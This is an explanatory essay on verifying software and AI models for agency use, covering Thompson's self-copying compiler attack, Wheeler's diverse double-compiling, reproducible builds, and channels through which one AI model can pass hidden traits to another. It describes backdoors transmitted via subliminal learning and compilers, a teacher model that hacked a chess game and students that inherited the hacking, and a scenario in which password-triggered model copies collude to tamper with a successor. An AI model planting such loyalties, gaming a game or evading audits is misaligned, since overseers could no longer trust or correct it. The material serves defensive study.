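A fellow's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises Executive Order 14409 because the NSA helps write the standard it then applies, and because the order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The proposal would have NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners after public comment. It cites an earlier government partnership on cyber defence. The first members of that partnership were mostly big cloud and security companies, and an official advisory committee criticised its unclear entry rules.

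Its second idea is to have federally funded research centres do the testing. These are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already do classified work. They are allowed to take little outside business, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. The proposal's cost estimate is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. An evaluator under Congress would presumably cost more, since it would have to build the secure facilities these centres already have.

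The centres would be a real improvement on auditors the developer picks. They would do much less to address loyalty to the executive, because the Defense Department would pay them and the director of the NSA would still make the final decision. The government has adopted neither idea.

#### Checkers who distrust each other

The remaining approach is to accept that every checker has loyalties and combine people whose loyalties conflict. Many American states have election workers from both main parties handle ballots together. In arms control, either side may also have rigged the measuring equipment. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the visiting inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take apart. A bipartisan team could test the document assistant in a similar way, with each party secretly writing half of the test files.

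Such a team fits the assumption of independence better than most, because an adversary would need to win over people who want different things. It would be poor at detecting a loyalty that both parties share, such as one to a company that donates to both. It might also deadlock over ideological bias.

No government is publicly known to have set up a team of this kind to approve AI models, but testers in other countries already provide something close to it. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, would not risk their careers by reporting that a model favours an American president. But the institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and the British government might hesitate to publish such a finding about an ally.

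## The compiler problem: trusting what built the program

Even honest and careful people work with tools that somebody else made. Suppose a reviewer reads every line of the document assistant's connecting code and finds nothing wrong. The server runs a translation of that code made by a program called a compiler, and the reviewer hasn't read the translation.

A processor carries out simple instructions encoded as numbers. Programmers prefer to write in languages people can read, such as C, and a compiler translates this source code into an executable, the file of numbers that the machine runs. A large executable holds millions of instructions, without the names and comments that make source code understandable. Nearly everyone therefore reviews the source code and trusts the compiler to translate it faithfully.

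That trust failed in 2015, when many Chinese developers downloaded Xcode, Apple's programming tools, from unofficial sites because the official download was slow. Someone had altered these copies so that apps built with them, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, sent information about the phone to the attacker. The developers' own source code was clean, so they could fix their apps by recompiling with Apple's genuine version. Three decades earlier, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a fault that recompiling would not remove.

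### Why a compiler can contain more than its source

A compiler is a program, so something has to compile it too. Developers usually write a C compiler in C or a close relative, because they know the language well and any improvement to the compiler also makes the compiler faster. Version 9 therefore compiles version 10, version 8 compiles version 9, and so on back to a first version that someone wrote in another language or by hand.

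In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) used a harmless example to show what a compiler can inherit this way. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source can define this code in terms of itself, with an instruction to output `\n` when the compiler reads `\n`. This works because the previous compiler already replaces `\n` with the right number.

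Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The old compiler rejects `\v`, so the programmer has to write the character's number, 11, in the source, compile once, and then replace the 11 with `\v`. The source no longer contains the number, but each compiler passes it on to the next one it compiles.

### A fault that copies itself

Thompson used the same property to hide a fault, in three steps:

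1. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added another alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it inserted both alterations into the result. This is possible because a program can contain enough of a description of itself to produce a complete copy, together with any extra material.
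3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and took both alterations out of the source.

From then on, compiling the clean source of the login program produces a login program with a secret password, and compiling the clean source of the compiler produces another tampered compiler. A reviewer who reads all the source will find nothing. Recompiling everything doesn't help, because the tampered compiler puts the fault back.

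Thompson said he had first read of the possibility in an Air Force report. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces it to Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 study of the Multics operating system. Accounts differ on whether anyone detected the attack when Thompson tried it inside Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that nobody did. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, cites forum posts for the claim that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. The forum posts are weak evidence, but the story is plausible. The fault has to recognise the compiler's source in every new version, and a large enough change could break or expose the fault. Wheeler warns that an attacker can plant several copies with different triggers, so that one survives.

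Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used another tool instead of the compiler, or even microcode, the instructions built into a processor. He also suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. No agency can write all its own software. Trusting the programmers doesn't solve the problem either, because honest programmers may not know what their compiler adds.

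Writing the connecting code in an interpreted language such as Python would only move the problem to the interpreter, which is itself a compiled program. The contractor would no longer produce a separate executable, but the agency would have to trust the compiler that built the interpreter. The agency could instead compile the source with a different company's compiler and compare the two executables, but this wouldn't settle the question either. The executables would almost certainly differ even if both companies were honest, since there are many ways to translate the same program, and no general method can decide whether two different executables always behave alike.

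### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler proposed compiling twice to address this problem in his doctoral dissertation at George Mason University. He developed the method from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998.

Suppose an agency wants to check a suspect compiler *A*, and *s* is the source code from which *A* is supposed to come. The agency also has an independent compiler *T*, from another developer, that can compile *s*. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the executable that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The procedure is:

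1. Have the suspect compile its own source, and check that c(*s*, *A*) = *A*.
2. Compile the same source with the independent compiler: *B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Use the result to compile the source again: *B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁).
4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

The first step only confirms that the agency has the right source and settings. A compiler with the fault Thompson described would pass this step, because it copies the fault into the new compiler it builds.

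*B*₁ and *A* will be different files, since *T* translates code in its own way. But if nobody has interfered, they do the same job, because both are translations of *s*. Wheeler compares this to a program that calculates 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its input is *s*, so *B*₁ and *A* must both produce the same executable. *B*₂ should therefore be identical to *A*.

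If *A* has Thompson's fault, it contains code that isn't in *s*. Nothing in the independent compiler would make it add that code, so *B*₁ and *B*₂ don't contain it, and the comparison shows a mismatch.

This reasoning requires the compiler that *s* describes to be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, which most AI training runs cannot guarantee. The agency also needs the source code and an exact record of how the developer built the compiler. The independent compiler must interpret the language as *s* requires and must not share the suspect compiler's fault. Under these conditions, Wheeler proved that a match means the executable corresponds to its source. (If an older compiler with different source built *A*, step 2 uses the older compiler's source instead.) He also proved that a compiler that has not been tampered with will always match if it was built as described.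 A mismatch therefore shows that one of the assumptions is false, but somebody still has to find out which one, and the cause may be harmless.

### Why the independent compiler can be a bad one

It might seem that the agency has only replaced one compiler it has to trust with another. But the test uses *T* on a single piece of source code, so *T* could be slow, full of errors in other areas, or even tampered with, provided none of this affects the result for *s*. The possible cases are:

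| Suspect compiler | What the independent compiler does to this source | Do the files match? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Translates it faithfully | Yes |
| Clean | Adds a fault that reaches the final file | No |
| Tampered | Translates it faithfully | No |
| Tampered | Adds a different fault that reaches the final file | No |
| Tampered | Adds exactly the same fault | Yes |

Only the last case gives false assurance. To cause it, an attacker would have to put the same fault into both compilers before knowing which independent compiler the agency will choose. The agency can repeat the test with several compilers, or write a simple one and keep it secret. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation, in which the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one weak point.

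Wheeler points out that a good independent compiler might be far too slow for an agency's daily work, or might produce slow programs. Using it for everything would also make the agency dependent on one compiler again, and an attacker could then concentrate on that compiler.

A more serious objection comes from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s. They had programmers work independently from the same specification, and found that the resulting programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. Two compilers might likewise mistranslate the same difficult code in the same way. Wheeler accepts that the test would then miss the error. But a fault that copies itself takes deliberate and rather clever programming, so two unconnected teams are very unlikely to produce the same one by accident.

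### What Wheeler's demonstrations found

Wheeler tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), a small compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC, the GNU project's much larger compiler, as the independent one. The files didn't match, and after a long search he found two innocent causes. The version of tcc he used mishandled certain conversions between kinds of number. As a result, when tcc had compiled itself, it sometimes chose a six-byte instruction where a three-byte one would have done the same thing. It also stored some ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte spaces and left whatever happened to be in the other two bytes. Once Wheeler had worked around both problems, the files were identical. (The number conversion fault turned out to be on tcc's own list of known defects.)

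Wheeler's next test was the only one that included a real attack. It used two Lisp compilers that the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk had written, one clean and one carrying Thompson's attack. Both compiled a factorial program identically, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. Wheeler's method produced a file that matched the clean compiler and differed from the tampered one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which a compiler does not need.

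The hardest test was of GCC itself, using Intel's compiler as the independent one. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. They couldn't, because Fedora hadn't recorded everything needed to build the same file again. So Wheeler built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4, an old version he chose partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile several newer ones.

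Even with his own copy of GCC, Wheeler had to do a lot of work to get the files to match. GCC wrote the name of its build folder into the finished file, so both builds had to use the same name. GCC's build instructions also failed to recompile one library at a stage when, according to the manual, they should have, so the finished compiler mixed two compilers' output. After Wheeler corrected this, the files matched bit for bit. The test showed that the method works on a compiler of industrial size, but it didn't verify any copy of GCC that other people were using.

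### Reproducible builds

Most of Wheeler's trouble came from builds that nobody could repeat exactly, and programmers have since worked hard on that problem. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files. Levsen (2026), a long-standing contributor to this work, lists the usual obstacles in the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, mainly timestamps and folder names that end up in the finished file.

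On 10 May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, "must ship reproducible packages" (a package is a program or library as Debian distributes it). The day before, the release team had begun blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible, from the next release. Gevers added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions.

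Levsen's figures from the same month come from a service that rebuilds Debian's packages and compares the results with the files Debian distributes:

| Debian release | Packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs | Packages that suit any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Next release ("forky") | 97.2% reproduced | 98.3% reproduced |
| Current release ("trixie") | 95.6% reproduced | 91.7% reproduced |

A separate test varies the build conditions to find out what can go wrong. In that test, Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, lists 95.4% of forky's packages for 64-bit PCs as reproducible and 3.3% as not. Most of the rest failed to build.

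An agency that runs the document assistant on Debian could use these results. A small tool lists the packages on a machine that the rebuilding service has not reproduced. In Levsen's example, it listed 60 of 2,268 packages. An unreproduced package isn't necessarily suspicious, since a stray timestamp is enough to put it on the list, but the agency would know which executables nobody can yet confirm match their source. Levsen also asks other people to set up rebuilding services, so that users don't have to rely entirely on him. He counts five or six for Debian so far.

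Reproducible builds are good at catching an intruder on one build machine, as at SolarWinds, because the altered file will differ from everyone else's. They don't catch the compiler tampering Thompson described, because the "same build environment" includes the same compiler. If Debian's compiler were tampered with, every rebuilder would get the same tampered file and report a match. A hundred matching rebuilds are therefore hardly better than one at detecting this kind of tampering.

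### Starting from 357 bytes

Another group of programmers is working on the first program in the chain of compilers. A Linux distribution normally starts from a collection of ready-made executables, including a compiler, that nobody can realistically check by reading. The programmer's notes *guix bootstrap (2023)* put such a collection at about 250 megabytes. Bootstrappable builds replace these executables with something a person can check, and build everything else from source.

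In 2023, GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that this software distribution could trace more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte program called hex0, which turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. The source of hex0 is its own bytes written out as digits, with comments, so there is almost no translation in which to hide anything. A person with a processor manual could check all 714 digits by hand.

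In the steps described in the GNU Guix manual, hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool called hex1, which leads through several more small tools to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. Programmers use these tools to build Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler, and work up from there to the usual tools. People can read the source code for every step, though there is far more of it than 357 bytes. The process also runs on an existing operating system, and *guix bootstrap* notes that people still have to trust the kernel, the core of that system.

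### Two ancestors are better than one good one

Guix's approach is the most thorough version of inheritance of trust, the inference that a program is sound because whatever built it was sound. The inference is valid only if every step was clean and nothing else interfered, and nobody can check every step of a long chain. Wheeler's method can give a clean result even if nobody knows whether either compiler is good, because the evidence is the agreement between two lines of descent that had no opportunity to pick up the same fault. A compiler built up from hex0 is therefore useful both as a working compiler and for comparison with one that came from decades of ordinary development.

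The comparison depends on the two lines being independent, and their independence is easy to overstate. In Wheeler's test of tcc, GCC was the independent compiler, but he had also used GCC to build the first in the series of tcc versions that led to the suspect one. If GCC had carried a fault aimed at tcc, both lines could have inherited it and the files could still have matched. This was acceptable for a demonstration, but a real check would need a different compiler. Two compilers with different names may also share code or derive from a third. In his test of GCC, Wheeler treated Intel's compiler as independent because Intel was a separate company with its own production process, and copying much of GCC's code would have exposed it to a copyright claim.

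Few agencies would want to run this test themselves. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could test each important compiler and publish the hashes of the matching source and executable, so that others need only compare hashes. He also suggests that governments could accept compilers for critical software only if they receive the source code and can build it with an alternative compiler. This seems a modest request of a supplier whose compiler is already open source. A company that keeps its source code secret could show it to a testing body under a confidentiality agreement, but the agency would then have to trust that body's findings.

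### What stays outside the test

A match covers only the software included in the test. An operating system could show the tester a clean file and then run a different one. To guard against this, the tester can read the disk from another computer, or treat the operating system as part of the "compiler" and rebuild it as well.

Hardware is harder to check. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle apply to the tools that make chips, but every real chip has small defects, so two chips are never identical the way two files can be. A manufacturer may also change a layout in ways that its contracts forbid the designers to see, so a tester might not know what a correct chip looks like. Running the test on two very different computers would make it harder for one faulty processor to affect both builds, but it wouldn't show that either processor was sound.

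The other large gap is that the test doesn't check whether the source code is safe. A match means that the executable does what the source describes, including anything harmful in it. Somebody still has to read the source, and programmers have held contests to write harmful code that looks innocent. Reading only the latest version may not be enough either. An attacker could put a self-copying fault into the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3. If the developers then compile version 3 with version 2, the fault is copied into the new executable even though it no longer appears in the source. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack, and his safest answer is to repeat the test for every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

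The agency could therefore rebuild the assistant's connecting code on separate machines, with a compiler that had passed Wheeler's test, and get the same file every time. But if the AI coding agent had left a security check out of the source code, all those files would lack it.

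## When AI systems build AI systems

A coding agent wrote the document assistant's connecting code, and an earlier AI system probably helped to build that agent. Thompson showed that a compiler can pass a hidden fault on to the compilers it builds. A model can affect its successor in more ways, because it can write the successor's code, generate its training text, grade its answers and review the result.

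### How much the models produce

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing puts Claude's share at over 90% of code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and it warns that no third party has verified several of its metrics. Anthropic also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial reason to publish a high number. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's figure for April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and notes that the code was subject to engineers' approval.

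An AI system can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, which examined the company's internal data for about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests either that staff overestimated their gains or that much of the work they now do faster was not what had limited progress.

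METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR called the figure uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to an Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

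An approving body can learn more from the prospectus's list of Claude's tasks than from any of the percentages. Infobae reports that Claude helps run experiments, generate and process training data, carry out automated evaluations and safety audits, and write and review code. People still direct this work, but they are short of time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic passed the human staff in total working hours in March 2026, and that by August the agents an employee directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employee.

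Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

### Code

AI models write some of the code that trains other models. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI system, while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

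An agent that rewrites a training program can change everything the program controls, including which documents it loads, the order it loads them in, and how it draws random numbers. Some of these changes would look innocent to a reviewer. Security researchers writing on the Cambridge blog Light Blue Touchpaper mention earlier work in which they subverted a model just by manipulating the order of its training data. Checking each file for poisoned data would not detect this attack, because the files themselves are unchanged.

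Code can also carry a message to other models that read it. Forethought describes a scenario in which a model already has a loyalty that a password triggers, and an insider puts that password into a company's code base. Each copy of the model that reads the password becomes disloyal and passes it to the copies it works with, and together they tamper with the next model. Forethought thinks such attacks could be catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

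No model is publicly known to have planted a fault in its successor by writing code. The evidence so far shows that models have the opportunity to do so, and that the amount of code is growing faster than the number of people who can read it. Code is still the easiest of these channels to check, because a person can read any part that seems important enough.

### Training text

A model trained on text generated by another model can pick up a trait from it, even when the text is unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats or owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite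 animal, the student often named the teacher's.

The trait passed when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation for this. If two models start from the same weights then, under suitable conditions, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the change in the other's weights. A preference for owls slightly alters which numbers the teacher picks, and a student with the same starting weights moves towards that preference as it learns to pick those numbers.

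A preference for owls is harmless, but researchers have since tried to pass on more worrying behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a simple backdoor by training it to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student learned from 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

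The students in these two tests were trained on the teacher's text and on the probabilities it assigned to 32 possible next tokens. A contractor who buys finished text doesn't get those probabilities. In another version of the experiment, the backdoor also passed through number sequences alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences. Passing on a skill took far less data. A teacher that was good at counting letters wrote 11,000 ordinary answers to unrelated instructions, and a student trained on them improved at counting letters from 27.3% accuracy to 59.8%. Those 11,000 answers are about as much text as the contractor might use for the document assistant. In every experiment, the student remained weaker than its teacher.

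Researchers now disagree about whether the two models need a common base. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small models, most with 160 million weights, and compared each with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. They counted a run as an exceedance if the student's preference was stronger than every control's.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
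|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a common base is not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is mostly small. Larger models give a similar picture, with some disagreement. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo and a Qwen model for three animals. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences that a Qwen model had written while prompted to love cats. A Llama student trained on them named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%. (Each setting had only one run.)

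Writing the text with a second model from a different family than the assistant's base model is a sensible precaution, but an agency shouldn't treat it as proof that the contractor is safe. Both *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and Tang and colleagues cite work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose can carry more hints than numbers can, and the assistant learned from prose.

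Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One paper is titled *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

The trait may also change as it passes from one model to another. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences that are similar but not identical to the teacher's. If the second model favours one shipping company, the assistant might favour a different one, and a test limited to the suspected principal's name could miss that preference.

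All this weakens the case for reading the training text. A person who spends eight weeks reading 10,000 summaries can catch open flattery, but not a preference conveyed through the choice of harmless words. The agency would get information the reader can't provide if it asked which model wrote the summaries, which base model that model was built from, and what instructions it was given.

### Grades

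A model can influence another without writing any of its training text. Tang and colleagues had the student write the text itself, then trained its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's preference for an animal still passed to the student, and in fewer training steps than with number sequences. A few hundred different pieces of text, reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. When the researchers removed animal names from the scoring, the transfer dropped sharply, but some remained if both models had the same base.

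Developers increasingly use this method, called on-policy distillation, to make small models from large ones. An inspector who read every document in such a training run would be reading text that the small model itself generated.

In reinforcement learning, the grader usually gives one score for a whole answer. That score contains much less information than a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens at every position, and Tang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a hidden trait can pass through it. An ordinary bias could, because a model learns to do whatever earns a high score. The model that put chocolate in its recipes had learned what its graders scored highly. If the second model had graded the assistant's practice summaries and given half a point more to those that favored one bidder, the assistant would have learned to favor that bidder. Someone could detect this by having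 another model grade the same summaries, but only if the contractor had kept the original scores.

Models also grade work for human readers. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, based on a Claude model's judgments of the sessions. Errors in those judgments wouldn't alter any weights, but they could lead the company to hand over more work than it should.

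### Reviews

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. The company tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. This is a useful result, because some very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the bugs were presumably all accidents, and Anthropic has not published how often the reviewer catches faults that someone hid on purpose.

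A bad AI reviewer does harm by letting a fault through, without adding anything to the model. Investigators who examine the finished model will find the fault but no sign of which reviewer ignored it, so they would also need the review records.

Review is also the channel where using one model for everything is riskiest. If the same model writes and reviews the code, any corruption in the model affects both the code and the review. Even an uncorrupted model may miss the same mistake in review that it missed when writing the code.

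### Conversion

The last channel is the compiler, ordinary software that converts a model into a form that runs fast on particular chips. Operators often run a model through one before putting it into use. The researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper demonstrated that a malicious compiler, like Thompson's, can insert a backdoor during the conversion. They conclude that the user has to assure the provenance of the whole chain, including the compiler and the order of the training data.

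A model can gain a working backdoor during compilation even if the compiler isn't malicious. Compilation changes a model's arithmetic very slightly, and *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model to exploit this change. In tests on six models and three compilers, the prepared models behaved like clean ones before compilation and had a working backdoor afterwards. The paper also found natural triggers in 31 of 100 real-world models.

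This matters to an agency because the audit usually happens before the cloud provider converts the weights for its own chips. The contractor might test the assistant's fine-tuned weights, and the agency might confirm their hash, but the agency would then run a converted file that nobody had examined. It can avoid this by testing the converted model and recording that file's hash, and by testing again whenever the provider converts the weights for new hardware.

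### "Built by trusted tools, therefore trusted"

Suppose the agency does everything it can to establish that the second model is sound. The developer is reputable, the weights match the published hash, and skilled auditors have found no problems. Can the agency infer that the text the model wrote and the assistant trained on it are also sound?

Verifying a tool can't establish that its output is sound, because a sound tool can still receive bad inputs. Just as a sound compiler faithfully translates harmful source code, a sound model may follow a harmful request. An employee of the contractor could ask the second model to write summaries that mention one bidder's reliability wherever this seems natural. Such requests are common in advertising, so a sound model would probably comply. The assistant would then learn the bias from text that a trusted model had written. Experiments on subliminal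 learning often begin with a sound teacher. The model that passed on a preference for cats was an ordinary one instructed to love them, and a hash check on its weights would have found nothing wrong.

To make the inference valid, the agency would have to add the premises that the prompts and source documents were sound, that nobody changed the text afterwards, and that the model is reliable at this particular job. The agency would then be relying on a full lineage record, in which the soundness of the tool is only one entry.

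In some cases the inference isn't needed. A mathematician who receives a proof from an unreliable colleague can check it. If the proof is in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. The checker will reject an invalid step whether the proof came from a person, a sound model or a compromised one. The user still has to trust the checker, which can be short enough to read, and make sure that the theorem as stated is the one they wanted proved.

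The contractor could use this for parts of the connecting code. It could ask the coding agent for a function that sends files only to addresses on an approved list, along with a formal proof that the function never does anything else. The agency would check the proof and could ignore the history of the agent. (The proof would cover the function's source code, so the compiler would still need attention.)

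Most of what the assistant does has no such proof, since nobody can write "this summary is fair" as a theorem. Many tasks can be partly verified. For example, anyone can time the training program that Claude speeds up, so nobody has to take its speed on trust. The fixed checks can show that the program still trains the model correctly, but only for what they test.

### Is a product tainted because a suspect model helped?

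The same reasoning applies to distrust. A model can affect a product only through some channel, and what the agency should do depends on the channel. The DeepSeek order's phrase "developed using" comes close to treating any contact with a suspect model as contamination, whatever the channel.

| What the suspect model did | What it could have passed on | How to remove most of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
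| Found a bug that a programmer then fixed | Almost nothing | Read the fix |
| Wrote part of the connecting code | A deliberate flaw | Review the code closely or rewrite it |
| Wrote training text for a model with the same base | Traits that nobody can see in the text | Generate new text with an unrelated model and fine-tune again |
| Wrote training text for a model with a different base | Usually much less through numbers, perhaps more through prose | Compare the assistant with a version trained on other text |
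| Graded the model's answers | Whatever its scores favoured | Grade a sample again with another model, and retrain if the scores differ |
| Reviewed the finished work | Nothing new, but it may have let faults through | Repeat the review |
| Found a formal proof that a checker accepted | Nothing, if the theorem is the right one | Nothing more is needed |

The one advantage of a blanket ban is that an official can apply it without understanding any of this. A ban is also reasonable when nobody kept records, because the agency then can't tell which row applies. But it would make the agency reject a good bug fix, and it might falsely reassure the agency about text from a model that nobody suspects.

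Doubts about an AI system that helped build a product remove a reason to think the product is free of faults, though they are not evidence of a fault. This distinction matters less to an approving body than it might seem, because the contractor has to give positive reasons for approval and must find another if the main one is lost.

### Ten generations

Small risks add up over a long line of models. If each generation had an assumed 1% chance of acquiring a new hidden fault, from a poisoned document or a dishonest engineer, and always passed its faults on, the chance that the latest model was compromised would grow with each generation.

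With no checks, a line is clean after *n* generations only if it escaped every time, so the chance that it is compromised is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 9.6% after ten generations.

Now add an independent auditor with no connection to the line. In each generation the auditor catches half of all faults, old or new, and the developer replaces the faulty model with a clean version. If *x*ₙ is the chance that generation *n* is compromised after its audit, then

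*x*ₙ₊₁ = ½ [*x*ₙ + 0.01(1 − *x*ₙ)].

This settles quickly at about 1% and stays there.

Finally, let each generation check its successor. A clean model is as good as the independent auditor and catches half of the new faults. A compromised model approves any successor that has its own fault. Only half of the new faults get into the line, but they never leave it, so the chance is

1 − 0.995ⁿ,

or about 4.9% after ten generations.

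| | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| Each generation checks its successor | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| Independent check | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

The two kinds of check are equally good in the first generation. The independent auditor does better later because it can still catch faults it missed in earlier generations. To match the auditor's 1% after ten generations, models checking their own successors would have to catch 90% of new faults instead of 50%.

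But this advantage depends on later audits having a new chance to catch the faults that earlier ones missed. Suppose the auditor always catches half of the possible kinds of fault and never catches the other half. It still catches 50% of new faults, but the ones it misses are never removed, and after ten generations the figure is 4.9% again. Even a completely honest auditor who uses the same test every year is therefore not much better than a model that checks its own successor.

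The calculation also makes two other unrealistic assumptions. It assumes somebody has a clean version to restore, which will be true only if the developer keeps old weights and knows which are good. It also assumes faults persist. A trait that passes only by subliminal learning would probably fade, since in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues the trait was weaker in every student than in its teacher. If a model could deliberately train its own loyalty into its successor, that loyalty wouldn't fade in this way.

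Ten generations may not take long. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would finish training ten models in a little over a year, although not every new model counts as a generation in the calculation.

### What could replace diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's test works because two sound compilers must end up with the same file. Two sound language models that do the same job will write different text, and the models trained on that text will have different weights. Training a second model on text from a different language model can still be useful, but the agency has to compare the two trained models' behaviour instead of their files.

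#### Models from rival developers

The closest equivalent for the document assistant would be to build it twice. The contractor would have two models from rival developers each write 10,000 summaries of the same documents, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each set. The agency would test both assistants with tenders that differ only in the bidder's name. If only one assistant favoured a bidder, the most likely cause would be the summaries it was trained on. If both did, the agency would examine the base model and the source documents, which the two assistants share.

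Comparing the two sets of summaries works because anyone who wanted to plant the same loyalty in both would have to get into two competing companies. As usual, the comparison wouldn't reveal a bias with a narrow trigger. The two companies' models may also not be fully independent, because developers train on the outputs of each other's models, as the Olmo team did with text from Qwen and GPT-4. The agency would therefore need to ask which other models were used to build each one.

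No agency is publicly known to have required a double build, though fine-tuning is cheap enough to make it practical. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a simpler check in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. The tests covered general misbehaviour, such as flattering users or helping with misuse, but not loyalty to a particular principal.

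#### Later models auditing earlier ones

A developer could also keep each model's weights, training data and logs so that better auditors can examine them in a few years. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who knows today's tests can adjust a planted loyalty until it passes them, but the attacker can't do this for tests that don't exist yet. The essay adds that deliberately planting a loyalty leaves traces in logs, data and code history, and that the prospect of discovery can deter an attacker with a career and a reputation. That prospect would deter many people almost as much if discovery were five years away as if it were a week away.

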